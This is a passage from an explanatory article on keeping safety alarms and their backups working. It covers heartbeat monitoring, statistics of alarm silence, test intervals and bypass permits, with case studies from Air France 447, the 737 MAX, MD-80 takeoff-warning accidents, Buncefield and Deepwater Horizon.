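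*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives a general rule for robots that detection and response together must take less time than the hazard takes to become unrecoverable. On Air France 447, only 3 minutes and 37 seconds passed between the start of the continuous stall warning and the impact, so a three-minute heartbeat would have been useless. When time is that short, the loss of the monitor has to trigger a safe action automatically. According to the survey, an immediate stop may suit a fixed robot arm but not a robot that is balancing or carrying a person.

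### Unusual quiet as evidence

A monitor that routinely raises alarms provides a rough heartbeat without any extra equipment. Suppose it raises 12 a week on average. If the alarms arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in a given period is e^(−*m*), where *m* is the number expected in that period. For three days, *m* is 12 × 3/7, or about 5.14, so the chance that a working monitor stays silent that long is e^(−5.14), or about 0.6%.

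The table gives the same calculation for other periods. Its third column shows how often a timer that restarts after every alarm would run out by chance. The last column assumes that alarms arrive in groups of three, with four groups a week.

| Length of silence | Chance for a given period | False alerts from a timer | Chance if alarms come in threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 18% | 113 a year | 56% |
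| 2 days | 3.2% | 20 a year | 32% |
| 3 days | 0.6% | 3 or 4 a year | 18% |
| 4 days | 0.1% | One every 18 months | 10% |
| 5 days | 0.02% | One every 8 years | 6% |

A probability of 0.6% leads to between three and four false alerts a year (third column) because each of the year's 626 alarms starts a new gap. A site that can tolerate only one false alert every few years needs a timer of about five days.

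The chance that the monitor is dead also depends on how often such monitors fail, so a figure of 0.6% does not mean that this one is 99.4% likely to be dead. If there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that it had failed just before the three days began, the silence raises that chance to about 1 in 7. That is ample reason to send a test event, but not to shut down a plant.

The assumption of independent arrivals often fails. One storm or broken pump can set off a dozen alarms, and even modest grouping makes a three-day silence 30 times as likely, as the last column shows. The alarm rate may also vary. If all 12 alarms come on working days, the chance of silence from Friday evening to Monday evening is 9%. After a planned shutdown begins, or after staff repair a sensor that caused most of the alarms, a working monitor can send none for weeks. The site's own records are a better guide than the formula.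 Staff can find the past year's longest gaps between alarms when they know the monitor was working, then set the timer slightly longer than those gaps, with separate limits for weekends and shutdowns.

This check is less precise than a heartbeat, but it covers some of what a heartbeat misses. It uses real alarms, so it can reveal missing sensors or a mistyped rule if those sensors or that rule normally trigger many of the alarms. It is of little use for a rare alarm, because reaching the 0.6% level takes about five times the average gap between alarms. That means minutes for FirstEnergy's busy alarm log but five years for an alarm that sounds once a year.

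### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

A heartbeat or self-test would have found no fault in the stall warning on Air France 447, because the warning was working as designed. It depended on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Small vanes measure this angle, and they need enough airflow to do so reliably. The designers had the computers treat the angle as invalid whenever all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, and without a valid angle there was no stall warning. BEA notes that this was meant particularly to prevent false warnings.

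The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds from 2:10:51 a.m. It then stopped, although the airplane was still stalled, near 35,000 feet and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The angle of attack was now more than 40 degrees, and the measured airspeeds had dropped so low that the computers rejected them.

After that, when the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the angle of attack decreased, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice, he reacted by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped. All 228 people on board died.

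The pilots had not responded to the 54 seconds of continuous stall warning, and BEA's investigators thought it was doubtless already too late to recover when the warning became intermittent. But they judged that the intermittent warning probably confused the captain, who had just returned to the cockpit. They recommended that Europe's aviation safety agency require a review of how stall warnings work at very low measured speeds.

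The designers had treated an invalid reading as a safe one. When an alarm loses valid input, it should raise a monitor-failure alert. If it is already sounding, it should also continue until valid readings show that the hazard has passed. This will sometimes prolong a false alarm, but people who hear an alarm stop usually assume the danger is over.

### The disagree alert on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors and a message, AOA DISAGREE, to warn pilots when their readings differed. FlightGlobal's *Lion 737 Max crew not alerted to sensor misalignment* reports that the message required a difference of at least 10 degrees for ten seconds. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with its sensor readings 21 degrees apart. The message did not appear, and the airplane crashed shortly after takeoff.

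The FAA's review of the 737 MAX (2020) found that the AOA Disagree alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display of the angle of attack. Boeing had intended the alert to be standard on every airplane. About 80% of the airlines had not bought the display, according to Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn't Work* (2019). Lion Air was one of them, and so was Ethiopian Airlines, which lost a 737 MAX in March 2019.

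Boeing's engineers had discovered the fault in 2017. The company decided that it did not affect safety and told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash, as AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019) recounts. A Boeing safety review in December 2018 reached the same conclusion. The company argued in its *737 MAX Updates* (2019) that pilots' checklists and training relied on other instruments, not the disagree alert.

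Mechanics also need to know when two sensors disagree. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor on the Lion Air airplane, and nobody detected the error. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, the Indonesian investigators, lists the missing alert among the contributing factors. The same sensor had caused trouble on the airplane's previous flight. Without the alert, that crew could not record a disagreement in the log, and the mechanics lacked a clue that might have led them to the sensor. The alert would have been most useful on the ground, because people there had hours to act on it.

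The comparison between the two sensors also had no effect on MCAS, the flight-control function that repeatedly pushed the nose down because it relied on one faulty sensor. Boeing changed the software so that MCAS uses both sensors and a single faulty one cannot activate it. Boeing also made the disagree alert work on every 737 MAX.

Somebody has to check each alert on every version of a product, starting with the version that has the fewest options. Sending two different angle-of-attack readings to a 737 MAX without the optional display would have revealed the fault in seconds.

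### Where the checking can stop

The outside service that waits for a heartbeat can also fail silently, so it could need its own alarm, and that alarm could need another. One outside layer is usually enough, as a rough calculation shows.

Suppose that an alarm system fails once a year, that a heartbeat can detect 90% of its failures, and that the outside service is down without anyone knowing 1% of the time. Each year, an average of 0.1 failures then go unreported because the heartbeat cannot detect them, and another 0.009 because the outside service is down. That is about one unreported failure every nine years. A perfect monitor for the outside service would improve this only to one every ten years. The site would do better to spend the money on stuck sensors, mistyped rules and the other failures that a heartbeat misses.

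The calculation depends on the outside service failing independently of the alarm system and being dead only 1% of the time. The site can meet the first condition by giving the service its own power, network and way to reach people. It can meet the second by having the two systems check each other. The outside service waits for the site's heartbeat, while the alarm system regularly contacts the outside service and raises an alert if it gets no answer. Either can then report the other's failure, so a failure goes unreported only if both are dead at once or neither check can detect the fault. The revised 737 MAX also uses mutual checking. A monitor that spans its two flight-control computers can shut down a wrong command to the horizontal tail without waiting for a pilot to react.

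The last step has to involve a person, but it should not depend on that person noticing that a routine message is missing. On a set date, somebody should deliberately stop the heartbeat and see whether the right phone rings. If it does not, the outside service or its route to that phone has failed, and the person finds out without another monitor.

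## Testing the warning before it is needed

A heartbeat shows that a message can get through, but not that the sensor would detect the hazard. To test that, somebody has to create the hazard, or something very close to it, and see whether the right person responds.

An *end-to-end* test exercises the whole alarm at once: the real sensor, the logic in its normal operating mode, the horn or screen, and the person who has to act. Most test buttons exercise only part of this. The button on many household smoke detectors checks the battery, the electronics and the horn, but no smoke enters the sensing chamber, so a detector with paint over its vents can pass the test every week for years.

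The table compares four ways to test the float switch on the gasoline tank, assuming that it has a fail-safe circuit.

| Test | What it exercises | What can still be broken |
|---|---|---|
| Press the horn's test button | Horn, lamp and battery | Float, switch and cable; someone may also have bypassed the switch |
| Unplug the cable at the tank | Cable, relay and horn | Float and switch |
| Lift the float by hand | Switch, cable and horn | The liquid might not lift the float, or the switch might be at the wrong height |
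| Raise the liquid to the alarm level | All the equipment | Faults that appear only in other conditions, such as extreme cold |

None of these tests shows how the operator would respond to a real alarm. To find out, the tester should sometimes run a test without telling the shift beforehand and time how long it takes someone to stop the delivery. Operators who expect a test at ten every Monday will probably silence the horn and go back to work, and they may do the same if the tank really overfills at that hour.

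### How an airliner's takeoff warning works

Flaps extend from the back of a wing and slats from the front to give extra lift at low speed. Most airliners need them to take off safely, and crews occasionally forget to extend them. The FAA's *Importance of Standard Operating Procedures* (2008) counts 49 accidents and incidents since 1968 that involved a wrong takeoff setting, with 392 deaths.

Airliners in the MD-80 family have a warning meant to catch wrong settings before takeoff. *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP*, the 2011 report by Spain's accident investigation commission (CIAIAC) on a crash in Madrid, describes how it works. The warning sounds if the airplane is on the ground, both throttle levers are forward and at least one of seven items is wrongly set. A recorded voice names the item, for example "slat" or "brake".

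Pilots can test this warning almost end to end. Before they start the engines, with the flaps and slats retracted, they push both levers forward and listen. This tests the wing sensors, the switches on the levers, the logic, the horn and the pilots' hearing without moving the airplane. They need to listen to the words as well as the horn, because the parking brake is also one of the seven items. On a parked airplane, the brake may set off the horn even if the slat sensor has failed.

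Testing a takeoff warning by moving the real throttle levers can reveal faults that a simulated test misses. In 1988 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 727 crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth after its crew tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats, and 14 people died. The warning stayed silent because a switch linked to one of the throttles had not closed, and investigators found contamination on its contacts. A test button that bypassed the switch would still have sounded the horn. On newer airliners a computer can simulate throttle movement and check the settings before takeoff. This is a good way to find forgotten flaps, but it does not test the switches on the levers.

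### Detroit, August 16, 1987

Northwest Airlines flight 255, an MD-82, crashed after taking off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crew had not used the taxi checklist to check that the flaps and slats were extended. The takeoff warning had no electrical power. A circuit breaker may have failed or the crew may have opened it, but investigators could not determine which.

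An FAA team then reviewed the takeoff warnings on large jets. It found that crews would not notice a fault in most of them, and that no rule required or even recommended a test before flight. The team concluded that all the systems would be reliable enough if airlines followed the manufacturers' advice on checking them, so its conclusion does not cover airlines that test less often.

On September 1, 1987, the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, sent a telex advising every airline with these airplanes to test the warning before each flight. All US operators had put the test on their checklists by May 1988, according to a 2009 article in Defense Daily. The Scandinavian airline SAS received the telex but did not add the test. Spanair, a Spanish airline that SAS partly owned, had inherited SAS's checklists. When CIAIAC later asked five other European airlines that flew these airplanes, only three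 tested the warning before every flight.

### Lanzarote, June 5, 2007

An MD-83 operated by the Austrian charter company MAP took off from Lanzarote without flaps or slats, and the takeoff warning did not sound. Overnight maintenance had left the warning switched off, as CIAIAC explains in *Report IN-022/2007* (2009).

The airplane's strobe lights flash only in flight. To check them on the ground, technicians opened a circuit breaker called K-33, which put many of the airplane's systems into flight mode. The takeoff warning works only on the ground, so opening the breaker also turned the warning off. Boeing intended the strobe check to be done every 450 flight hours. But the card for a separate three-day inspection asked for a check of "external lights", and the technicians included the strobes, some of them every day.

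Technicians left the breaker open two nights running. After the first night, a crew saw several fault indications while taxiing and turned back. Technicians closed the breaker but, to explain the delay, falsely wrote in the log that they had found a damaged wire. The next night's technicians therefore had no reason to be careful with the breaker, and somebody again forgot to close it.

The crew that took over in the morning was supposed to test the takeoff warning before leaving Madrid and again at Lanzarote, but skipped both tests. On both flights they also saw the fault indications that had made the previous crew turn back, and carried on. At Lanzarote they forgot to set the flaps. The airplane stalled as it left the ground and rolled as far as 63 degrees to one side and 60 to the other. The pilots regained control once the airplane had passed 200 knots, and landed with all 146 people unhurt.

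Either test would have exposed the open breaker. When investigators opened it in a simulator and on a similar airplane, the takeoff warning failed its test both times.

### Madrid, August 20, 2008

Spanair flight 5022, an MD-82, was about to take off from Madrid for the Canary Islands when the crew noticed that the outside-air temperature probe was reading as high as 104 °C. The probe's anti-ice heater, which should run only in flight, was running on the ground. The crew returned to the parking area, where technicians opened the heater's circuit breaker, Z-29, and released the airplane, since the rules allowed it to fly without the heater if no icing was forecast.

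The crew had extended the flaps for the first attempt and retracted them after parking. After restarting the engines they began a checklist that ended with the flaps and slats, but the captain asked the first officer to request permission to taxi before he reached that item. Just before takeoff the first officer called out the flap setting as 11 degrees, but the flaps were still retracted. CIAIAC believes he did not check the instruments. The takeoff warning did not sound. The airplane stalled as it left the ground, climbed no higher than 40 feet and crashed, killing 154 of the 172 people on board.

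The suspected relay, R2-5, controls both the heater and the takeoff warning. On the ground, the airplane's weight compresses the nose gear, and switches there close a circuit that sends current through the relay's coil. The coil moves several sets of contacts, one of which enables the takeoff warning while another cuts power to the heater. In flight the current stops, and a spring moves the contacts back. This is the reverse of a fail-safe circuit, because if the coil loses power on the ground, the relay returns to its flight position and disables the warning.

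Laboratories examined the relay three times. In the first, it behaved oddly when it grew warm, but nobody could tell whether the crash had caused this. In the second, it worked normally. The third showed that two of the heater's contacts had melted together and later separated. That would explain why the heater ran on the ground, but not why the warning did not sound, because the other contacts kept working when investigators clamped one set together.

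A dead coil or a loss of power to the relay would have affected both systems. But the coil passed its tests, and other equipment with the same power supply had behaved normally before takeoff. CIAIAC therefore found no evidence of a relay fault that would have silenced the warning. It could not rule out a fault in the wiring, the throttle switches or the warning unit, because the crash had destroyed them or investigators never found them.

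The relay remains a plausible cause because it had disabled the warning on other airplanes. Boeing knew of 13 cases between 2000 and 2008 in which the warning failed its preflight test and a new R2-5 relay fixed it. In six more cases, the warning failed its test and the probe also overheated, and a new relay fixed four of them.

In October 2008 the NTSB disabled parts of the system one after another on an MD-88, a similar airplane, at Washington's Reagan National Airport. Each time, the testers pushed the throttles forward with the flaps and slats wrongly set.

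| What the testers disabled | Did the takeoff warning sound? | What else they noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Heater breaker (Z-29) | Yes | No fault in the warning |
| Ground-sensing breaker (K-33) | No | High probe temperature, a stall-warning fault light, a silent cooling fan and uneven engine speeds |
| Power to the R2-5 relay | No | High probe temperature |
| Power to the relay, and Z-29 | No | Nothing to show that the relay or the warning had failed |
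| K-33 and Z-29 | No | As for K-33, but without the high temperature |

The first row shows that the technicians in Madrid did not turn off the warning by opening Z-29. The fourth shows that if the relay had lost power, the hot probe would have been the main clue, and they would have unknowingly removed that clue by opening Z-29.

Spanair's checklist required crews to test the warning only before the first flight of the day. The crew probably tested it in Barcelona that morning, and it probably passed, since under the rules they could not have left otherwise. The probe had overheated on the ground six times in three days, but never before a first flight. If an intermittent fault was affecting both the heater and the warning, crews were doing the daily test at the wrong times to find it.

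### What the rules required

US rules did not require a takeoff warning when the MD-80 family was approved. The requirement came in March 1978 and did not apply to existing designs, though the large manufacturers fitted the warnings anyway. The FAA regarded the warning as a backup for the crew, so it classified it as "non-essential", a category for systems whose failure does not make the airplane unsafe. Most of the systems the FAA reviewed after Detroit had not needed a reliability study for approval.

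The classification was based on the failure of the warning by itself. A failed warning does no harm if the crew set the flaps, and a crew that forgets them is in little danger if the warning sounds. The two failures together can destroy the airplane, and the crew has no way of knowing that the warning has already failed.

After the Detroit crash, the FAA's team recommended a test before each flight, a light to show when the warning had no power, a more reliable design and an end to nuisance warnings during taxiing on one engine. In 1990 the agency required the last of these changes on the DC-9 and MD-80. In 1993 it issued guidance that treated the warning as essential, because a failed warning combined with a wrong setting could be catastrophic. Europe adopted equivalent guidance. But the MD-88 that the NTSB tested in 2008 still gave its crew no clear sign that the takeoff warning had failed.

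On October 29, 2008, ten weeks after the Madrid crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a directive requiring a test of the warning before engine start on every flight of a DC-9, MD-80, MD-90 or Boeing 717. A week later the FAA recommended that airlines review their procedures and pointed them to the manufacturer's advice, but it did not require the test.

The NTSB thought this was too weak. In a 2009 letter quoted by Defense Daily, it pointed out that the telex was over 20 years old and that some airlines might not know of it. It asked the FAA to require the test before every flight. It also wanted a new design standard requiring either that no single failure could disable the warning or that the crew would get a clear alert when it was lost. It said the existing standards still permitted a design like the DC-9's, but CIAIAC read the 1993 guidance as stricter than that.

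CIAIAC reported in 2011 that the European authority required the test, while the U.S. authority only recommended it. Both treated the loss of the warning as severe. An airline may not start a flight if it knows the warning is not working. Directives can change, so operators of these airplanes should follow the current flight manual.

### How often to test

The best test interval depends on how often the alarm fails, how often people need it and how much harm a test can do. By the earlier formula, if a tank reaches its alarm level *D* times a year, its float switch will miss about *D*λ*T*/2 of those events, where λ is the switch's hidden failure rate and *T* is the test interval. More frequent tests reduce this number.

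But raising the liquid to the alarm level can itself cause an overflow. Let *s* be the chance of this in each test. The site does 1/*T* tests a year, so testing causes *s*/*T* overflows a year. If an overflow during a test is as bad as an unwarned one, the site should make the total, *D*λ*T*/2 + *s*/*T*, as small as possible. The total is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*s* / *D*λ)

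In the worked example, λ was 0.0175 a year and *D* was 0.1. If one test in 1,000 causes an overflow, the best interval is about 13 months. Testing monthly would make the total more than six times as high, mostly because of overflows that the tests cause. With a safer method that causes an overflow in only one test in 100,000, the best interval falls to 39 days. Because of the square root, a fourfold error in any of the three estimates changes the interval only by a factor of two, so rough figures are good enough.

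Tests can also leave the alarm disabled, as happened with the strobe check at Lanzarote and with the high-level switch at Buncefield, which was disabled by the position of its test lever. Suppose that one test in 100 leaves the alarm off until the next test. The alarm is then off at least 1% of the time, however often the site tests it. Total downtime is about 1.9% with yearly tests and still about 1.1% with monthly tests. Ending each test with a check that the alarm is back in service is therefore a better remedy than testing more often. On Boeing's strobe card, this step was to close the breaker and make sure that the lights stopped flashing.

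Wear has a similar effect if a test sometimes breaks the part it exercises. More often, the test uses up some of the part's life. The R2-5 relay had a rated life of at least 100,000 operations, and CIAIAC estimated that it operated twice per flight. A test that operated it once more before each flight would bring it to that limit after about 33,000 flights instead of 50,000. The takeoff-warning test avoids this because it moves the throttle levers without switching the relay.

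People skip tests, and this does more damage than the number of missed tests suggests. If they skip a fraction *k* at random, the alarm is dead for (1 + *k*)/(1 − *k*) times as long. Skipping half the tests triples the dead time, because the skipped tests sometimes come in long runs. A site should use the actual test interval from its records, not the one in its procedures.

Testing the takeoff warning before every flight makes sense because the test takes seconds and does almost no harm, and because crews need the warning fairly often. NASA's database of voluntary reports has 88 takeoff warnings caused by wrong flap settings between 1988 and 2009, about four a year, and many crews presumably reported nothing.

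Suppose an airplane makes five flights a day and its warning has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each flight. If the crew test the warning only in the morning, it will not work on an average of 2 takeoffs in 10,000, because it could have failed on any earlier flight that day, and the number of earlier flights rises from zero at the first takeoff to four at the fifth. Testing before every flight removes nearly all of this risk, leaving only failures between the test and the takeoff.

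Some events, such as maintenance, should prompt a test even when none is scheduled. Technicians in Madrid had worked on the Spanair airplane less than an hour before it crashed. After the crash, the airline began to require the complete prestart checklist, including the system tests, following any maintenance.

### Whether a hurried crew will do the test

The main objection to testing the warning before every flight is that the test relies on the crew, whose mistakes the warning should catch. A crew too rushed to set the flaps may also skip the test.

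The accidents give this objection some support. The Lanzarote crew skipped the test twice in one morning, although it was on their checklist. *Lift Deficit* (Lacagnina, 2012) describes the pressure on the Madrid crew, who were over an hour late with a hot cabin full of passengers. They asked for permission to start on the wrong radio frequency, which suggested to CIAIAC that they had not prepared the cockpit again after the repair. The test was item 49 of 59 on the prestart checklist. Even if Spanair had required it before every flight, the crew might well have missed it.

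A crew can also do the test and ignore the result. In July 2009 the pilots of another Spanair airplane, an MD-87 in Palma de Mallorca, noticed a high probe temperature and remembered the accident. They tested the takeoff warning and it failed. They checked the flaps and slats themselves and took off, though the rules did not allow takeoff with the warning inoperative. Technicians in Barcelona could not reproduce the fault, but they replaced the R2-5 relay and the high temperatures stopped.

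If the warning has been dead for several flights, earlier crews have had their own chances to find it, even if the crew that forgets the flaps also skips the test. Suppose that an ordinary crew skips the test on one flight in 20, and a hurried crew on one in two. If the warning died before the previous three flights, and ordinary crews flew them, the chance that all three missed it is 1 in 8,000. The hurried crew's own test matters mainly when the warning has failed since the last flight, and it will catch half of the failures that are present when the test is due. This reasoning fails when one careless crew makes several flights in a row, as at Lanzarote, or when the fault comes and goes.

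The timing of the test also helps, because pilots do it before they start the engines, when they usually have fewer distractions than during taxiing. For the same reason, EASA's *Monitoring of Take-Off Slats/Flaps Settings during Departure* (2011) advised airlines to have crews set the flaps before leaving the parking area where possible. A 2009 version also suggested that ground staff, who do not share the crew's workload, check the flaps from outside. EASA dropped that idea after comments from airlines and has since withdrawn the whole bulletin.

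The test is therefore still worth including, although the objection is a good reason not to rely on it alone. On an MD-80, where the warning could fail without any indication, moving the throttle levers to test it took a few seconds and was the easiest protection available. The designer of a new system should follow the NTSB's recommendation and have the warning signal its own failure, so that even a crew that forgets the test will know the warning isn't working.

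## Keeping the backup working through repairs, replacements and bypasses

A backup alarm can pass its test and be out of action hours later because a technician left it in the wrong position. It can also fail when a buyer orders a slightly different part, or when a supervisor switches it off to stop nuisance alarms and forgets to turn it back on. The tank that overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England had an independent backup, but the way people tested it helped to disable it.

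### Buncefield, December 11, 2005

Tank 912 could hold 6 million liters of gasoline. A servo gauge measured the level and could set off three alarms in the control room as the tank filled. If the gasoline rose past all three alarm levels, a separate high-level switch was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. *Buncefield*, published in 2011 by the two British agencies that jointly regulate major hazards as the COMAH Competent Authority, explains why both the gauge and the switch failed.

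A delivery began at 6:50 p.m. on December 10. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck, and its reading stayed flat while fuel kept arriving at about 550 cubic meters an hour. All three gauge alarms relied on that reading, so none of them sounded. The switch did not activate either, and at 5:37 a.m. gasoline began to spill from vents in the roof. Tanker drivers and passersby noticed a cloud of white vapor and told the staff. Somebody pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. Nobody died, but *Gasoline Storage Tank Overfilled* (Marsh, 2026) reports 43 injuries and a cost of £894 million.

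The staff had two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the overflow, during which nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity flowed in. But the gauging system had only one screen, and Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. The system could also compare the expected movement of fuel with the actual change in level, but nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912 that night. The screen also had a red emergency stop button, but several supervisors did not know that it had never been connected.

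The gauge had stuck 14 times in the 102 days since the tank returned to service after maintenance. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. Engineers from the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, came out four times. They noted stiff gears and bearings that needed replacing, but nobody replaced the bearings.

A backup is needed far more often when the main monitor fails about once a week. The earlier worked example assumed one demand on the switch every ten years. At Buncefield's rate, the gauge would stick 50 times a year. If only one of those failures went unnoticed near the end of a delivery, the switch would face one demand every year.

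### How a lowered lever disabled the switch

A lid floated on the gasoline inside the tank, and a weight hung from the switch above it. When the lid rose far enough to lift the weight, a magnet inside the switch rose too and operated electrical contacts. A lever on the outside let a technician raise the magnet by hand to test the alarm without filling the tank.

The lever was supposed to stay horizontal, which left the magnet just below the contacts and free to rise. Raising the lever simulated a full tank. Lowering it was useful only on switches that warn of a nearly empty tank. On Tank 912, lowering the lever disabled the alarm because internal stops then kept the magnet from reaching the contacts, even if the lid lifted the weight.

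Motherwell installed the switch on July 1, 2004, without the padlock needed to hold its lever horizontal. After a test, the hanging weight could pull the lever down. At the next test, the technician raised the lever again, the magnet reached the contacts and the alarm sounded. The switch could therefore pass every test but not work between tests, so testing it more often would not have helped. The Health and Safety Executive's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), first issued in July 2006, warned other sites about this fault. The alert reached 108 companies within two weeks, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield* (2006).

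The previous switch would probably have revealed a dropped magnet because its contacts were arranged differently. Its magnet normally sat level with the contacts and held them closed. If the magnet moved up or down, the contacts opened and the alarm sounded. The new switch had changeover contacts, and its magnet normally sat below them. If the magnet dropped farther, the contacts stayed as they were and no alarm sounded. However, the Health and Safety Executive added in 2010 that some switches with the older type of contact had the same weakness, depending on where the magnet sat.

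The backup also relied on equipment it should not have shared. Its shutdown signal passed through the plant's control computers on the way to the pipeline valves, so a computer fault could have blocked the shutdown even if the switch worked. This does not seem to have mattered on the night. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) reports that the control system had no record of receiving the final alarm, which suggests that the failure occurred before the signal reached it.

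### Why nobody knew what the padlock was for

TAV Engineering, the manufacturer, had introduced a switch with a built-in test device in 1987. On that model, a small plate rested in a slot when not in use, and the padlock was only extra security. In 1996 TAV replaced the plate with a lever that was easier to reach and needed fewer parts. The lever had no slot, so the padlock became essential. TAV checked that the new design did everything the old one did, but it did not do a full failure analysis covering what would happen without the padlock.

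TAV's instructions told users to relock the lever after a test, but described the padlock as a security feature. Many users took this to mean that it protected against tampering, and left it off because their sites were already secure. Motherwell's staff seem to have made the same assumption. A sentence explaining that the alarm might not work without the padlock would have given them a reason to fit it.

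The companies also treated the new switch as a "like for like" replacement. The depot does not appear to have supplied any design data, so Motherwell prepared the order from its own records and earlier purchases. TAV did not question the order. The new switch had a small weight instead of a large displacer, a lever instead of a pull cord, and different contacts. The technicians could have seen the first two differences when they removed the old switch.

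The depot's safety report required a formal review before anyone replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out. A court later convicted TAV and Motherwell of safety offenses and fined each £1,000.

### Months without a working switch

The depot had already been running tanks without a working backup. In March 2003 staff missed the monthly tests on Tanks 911 and 912 because the pull cords had failed. The cord on Tank 912 was repaired. In September the records listed the switch on Tank 911 as "U/S" (unserviceable), and over the next few months they showed both failed and apparently successful tests.

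Managers decided in March 2004 to replace both switches. By the first week of April, staff knew that the switch on Tank 912 was not working, but the new switches were not installed until the start of July. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, Tank 911, a very busy gasoline tank, ran without a switch for at least nine months. Investigators found no evidence of a special procedure to prevent an overflow in the meantime.

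The monthly tests had other weaknesses:

- The written procedure named a make of switch that the depot did not use for this purpose. Nobody revised it for the new switches, and it had no step for refitting the padlock.
- Staff did the tests alongside the month-end measurement of fuel stocks, which seems to have taken priority. The records did not make clear who was responsible or whether every tank in use had been tested.
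- The first recorded test of the new switches was the one due at the end of July, which staff completed in August.
- Staff tested the automatic shutdown only once a year, from a single tank.

### A bypass permit

A site that has to run without an alarm should treat running without it as a temporary exception and make someone responsible for that exception. The permit below is an invented example based on the situation at Tank 912 in April 2004.

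| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alarm out of service | High-level switch on Tank 912, including the final alarm and automatic shutdown |
| Reason | Switch not working; replacement on order |
| Remaining protection | Tank gauge and its three alarms |
| Owner | A. Reed, operations manager |
| Start | Monday, April 5, 2004, 8:00 a.m. |
| Expiry | Thursday, April 8, 2004, 8:00 a.m. Deliveries to the tank then stop unless Reed's manager signs a new permit |
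| Substitute watch | One named person per shift with no other duties. Before the delivery, measure the contents by hand (2,000 cubic meters). During it, phone the pipeline operator every 30 minutes for the volume pumped. Order a stop at 2,300 cubic meters |
| Stop the delivery at once if | The gauge sticks, the pipeline operator does not answer or the watcher has to leave |
| Notice to others | Tag on the alarm panel; entry on the list of disabled alarms |
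| Return to service | Test the new switch and padlock the lever. A second person checks the lock, and both sign |

The Health and Safety Executive suggests close supervision and dipping (measuring the level by hand) as temporary measures. The permit also includes the phone calls because the person watching the level must not rely on the gauge that the switch was backing up. The calls also give that person a regular task, which is more realistic than asking someone to stare at a screen all night.

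The limit of 2,300 cubic meters allows for a sudden increase in flow. Shortly before the explosion at Buncefield, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic meters an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. If the flow rose that much just after a call, when the total was slightly below the limit, another 450 cubic meters could arrive before the next call. The tank would then hold about 4,750 cubic meters, and there would be more than 80 minutes to stop the delivery before the tank overflowed.

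Deliveries stop when the permit expires, so the tank doesn't stay in use without a backup just because everyone is too busy to deal with the problem. Tank 912 would have needed 29 three-day permits between April 5 and July 1, and signing each one would have reminded a senior manager that the tank had no overfill protection. Signing could become routine, so the site should also limit the number of permits, perhaps to three, after which the tank stays out of use.

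This permit would have helped in 2004 but would not have prevented the 2005 explosion, because by then everyone thought the switch was working.

### Bypasses on the Deepwater Horizon

Some bypasses become permanent because they solve a daily annoyance. The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 people. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes a control panel on the rig that was kept under air pressure to keep flammable gas out. A safety system was designed to cut the power if the pressure fell. The crew bypassed this system to avoid unnecessary shutdowns, and the chief electrician had been told that it had "been in bypass for five years". A bypass needed for that long is a sign that the equipment needs to be redesigned.

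The rig's general alarm became a subject of dispute. Mike Williams, the chief electronics technician, testified in July 2010 that it was "inhibited". Claims Journal (2010) reported that, according to Williams, managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. Truthdig's *Alarms Were Disabled on Doomed Oil Rig*, quoting the Los Angeles Times, adds that he had discovered this about a year before he testified.

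The U.S. Coast Guard drew a narrower conclusion from his testimony. It found that the crew routinely inhibited certain gas detectors, so that gas would show on the control panel but no alarm would sound. It gave the same reason, but said the general alarm was manual and that an officer on the bridge was supposed to sound it once two gas detectors had gone off.

In *Critical Alarms*, the maritime news site gCaptain disputed both the effect of inhibiting the alarms and the motive for it. It said that inhibiting an alarm stopped only the automatic actions the alarm would have triggered, and that the bridge crew still received the warning. It argued that the rig did not need those actions because enough people were on watch.

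The bridge received several gas alarms that night, but the officer on watch did not sound the general alarm until the explosions. "It was a lot to take in," she said later. Whatever the reason for it, the arrangement left one overloaded person to warn the rest of the crew. An earlier general alarm might not have saved many lives, though, because the drilling crew already knew that they were losing control of the well and had very little time.

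A rig can reduce false alarms without relying entirely on the watch officer. In the forum thread *Deepwater Horizon alarms were switched off 'to help workers sleep'*, someone who claimed to have worked on another of the company's rigs recalled having two minutes to acknowledge an alarm before the general alarm sounded automatically. The claim is unverified, but the idea is sound if the officer must judge the alarm to be false rather than merely acknowledge it, because the Deepwater Horizon's officer was acknowledging alarms too.

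A bypass must also be visible to the people it affects. An audit in September 2009 found that the drillers' fire and gas panel was showing faults and overrides that made the system inoperable, and that the driller and assistant driller on duty were unaware of this.

### Reviewing a replacement

A replacement review should compare how the old and new parts fail as well as what they do. For the Buncefield switches, it might have looked like this:

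| Question | Old switch | New switch |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when the tank is too full? | Alarm sounds | Alarm sounds |
| What happens if the magnet drops? | Alarm sounds | No alarm, and the switch stops working |
| What happens if the test device fails? | Broken cord prevents the test | Dropped lever disables the switch, but the test still passes |
| What must a person do after a test? | Release the cord | Return the lever to horizontal and padlock it |

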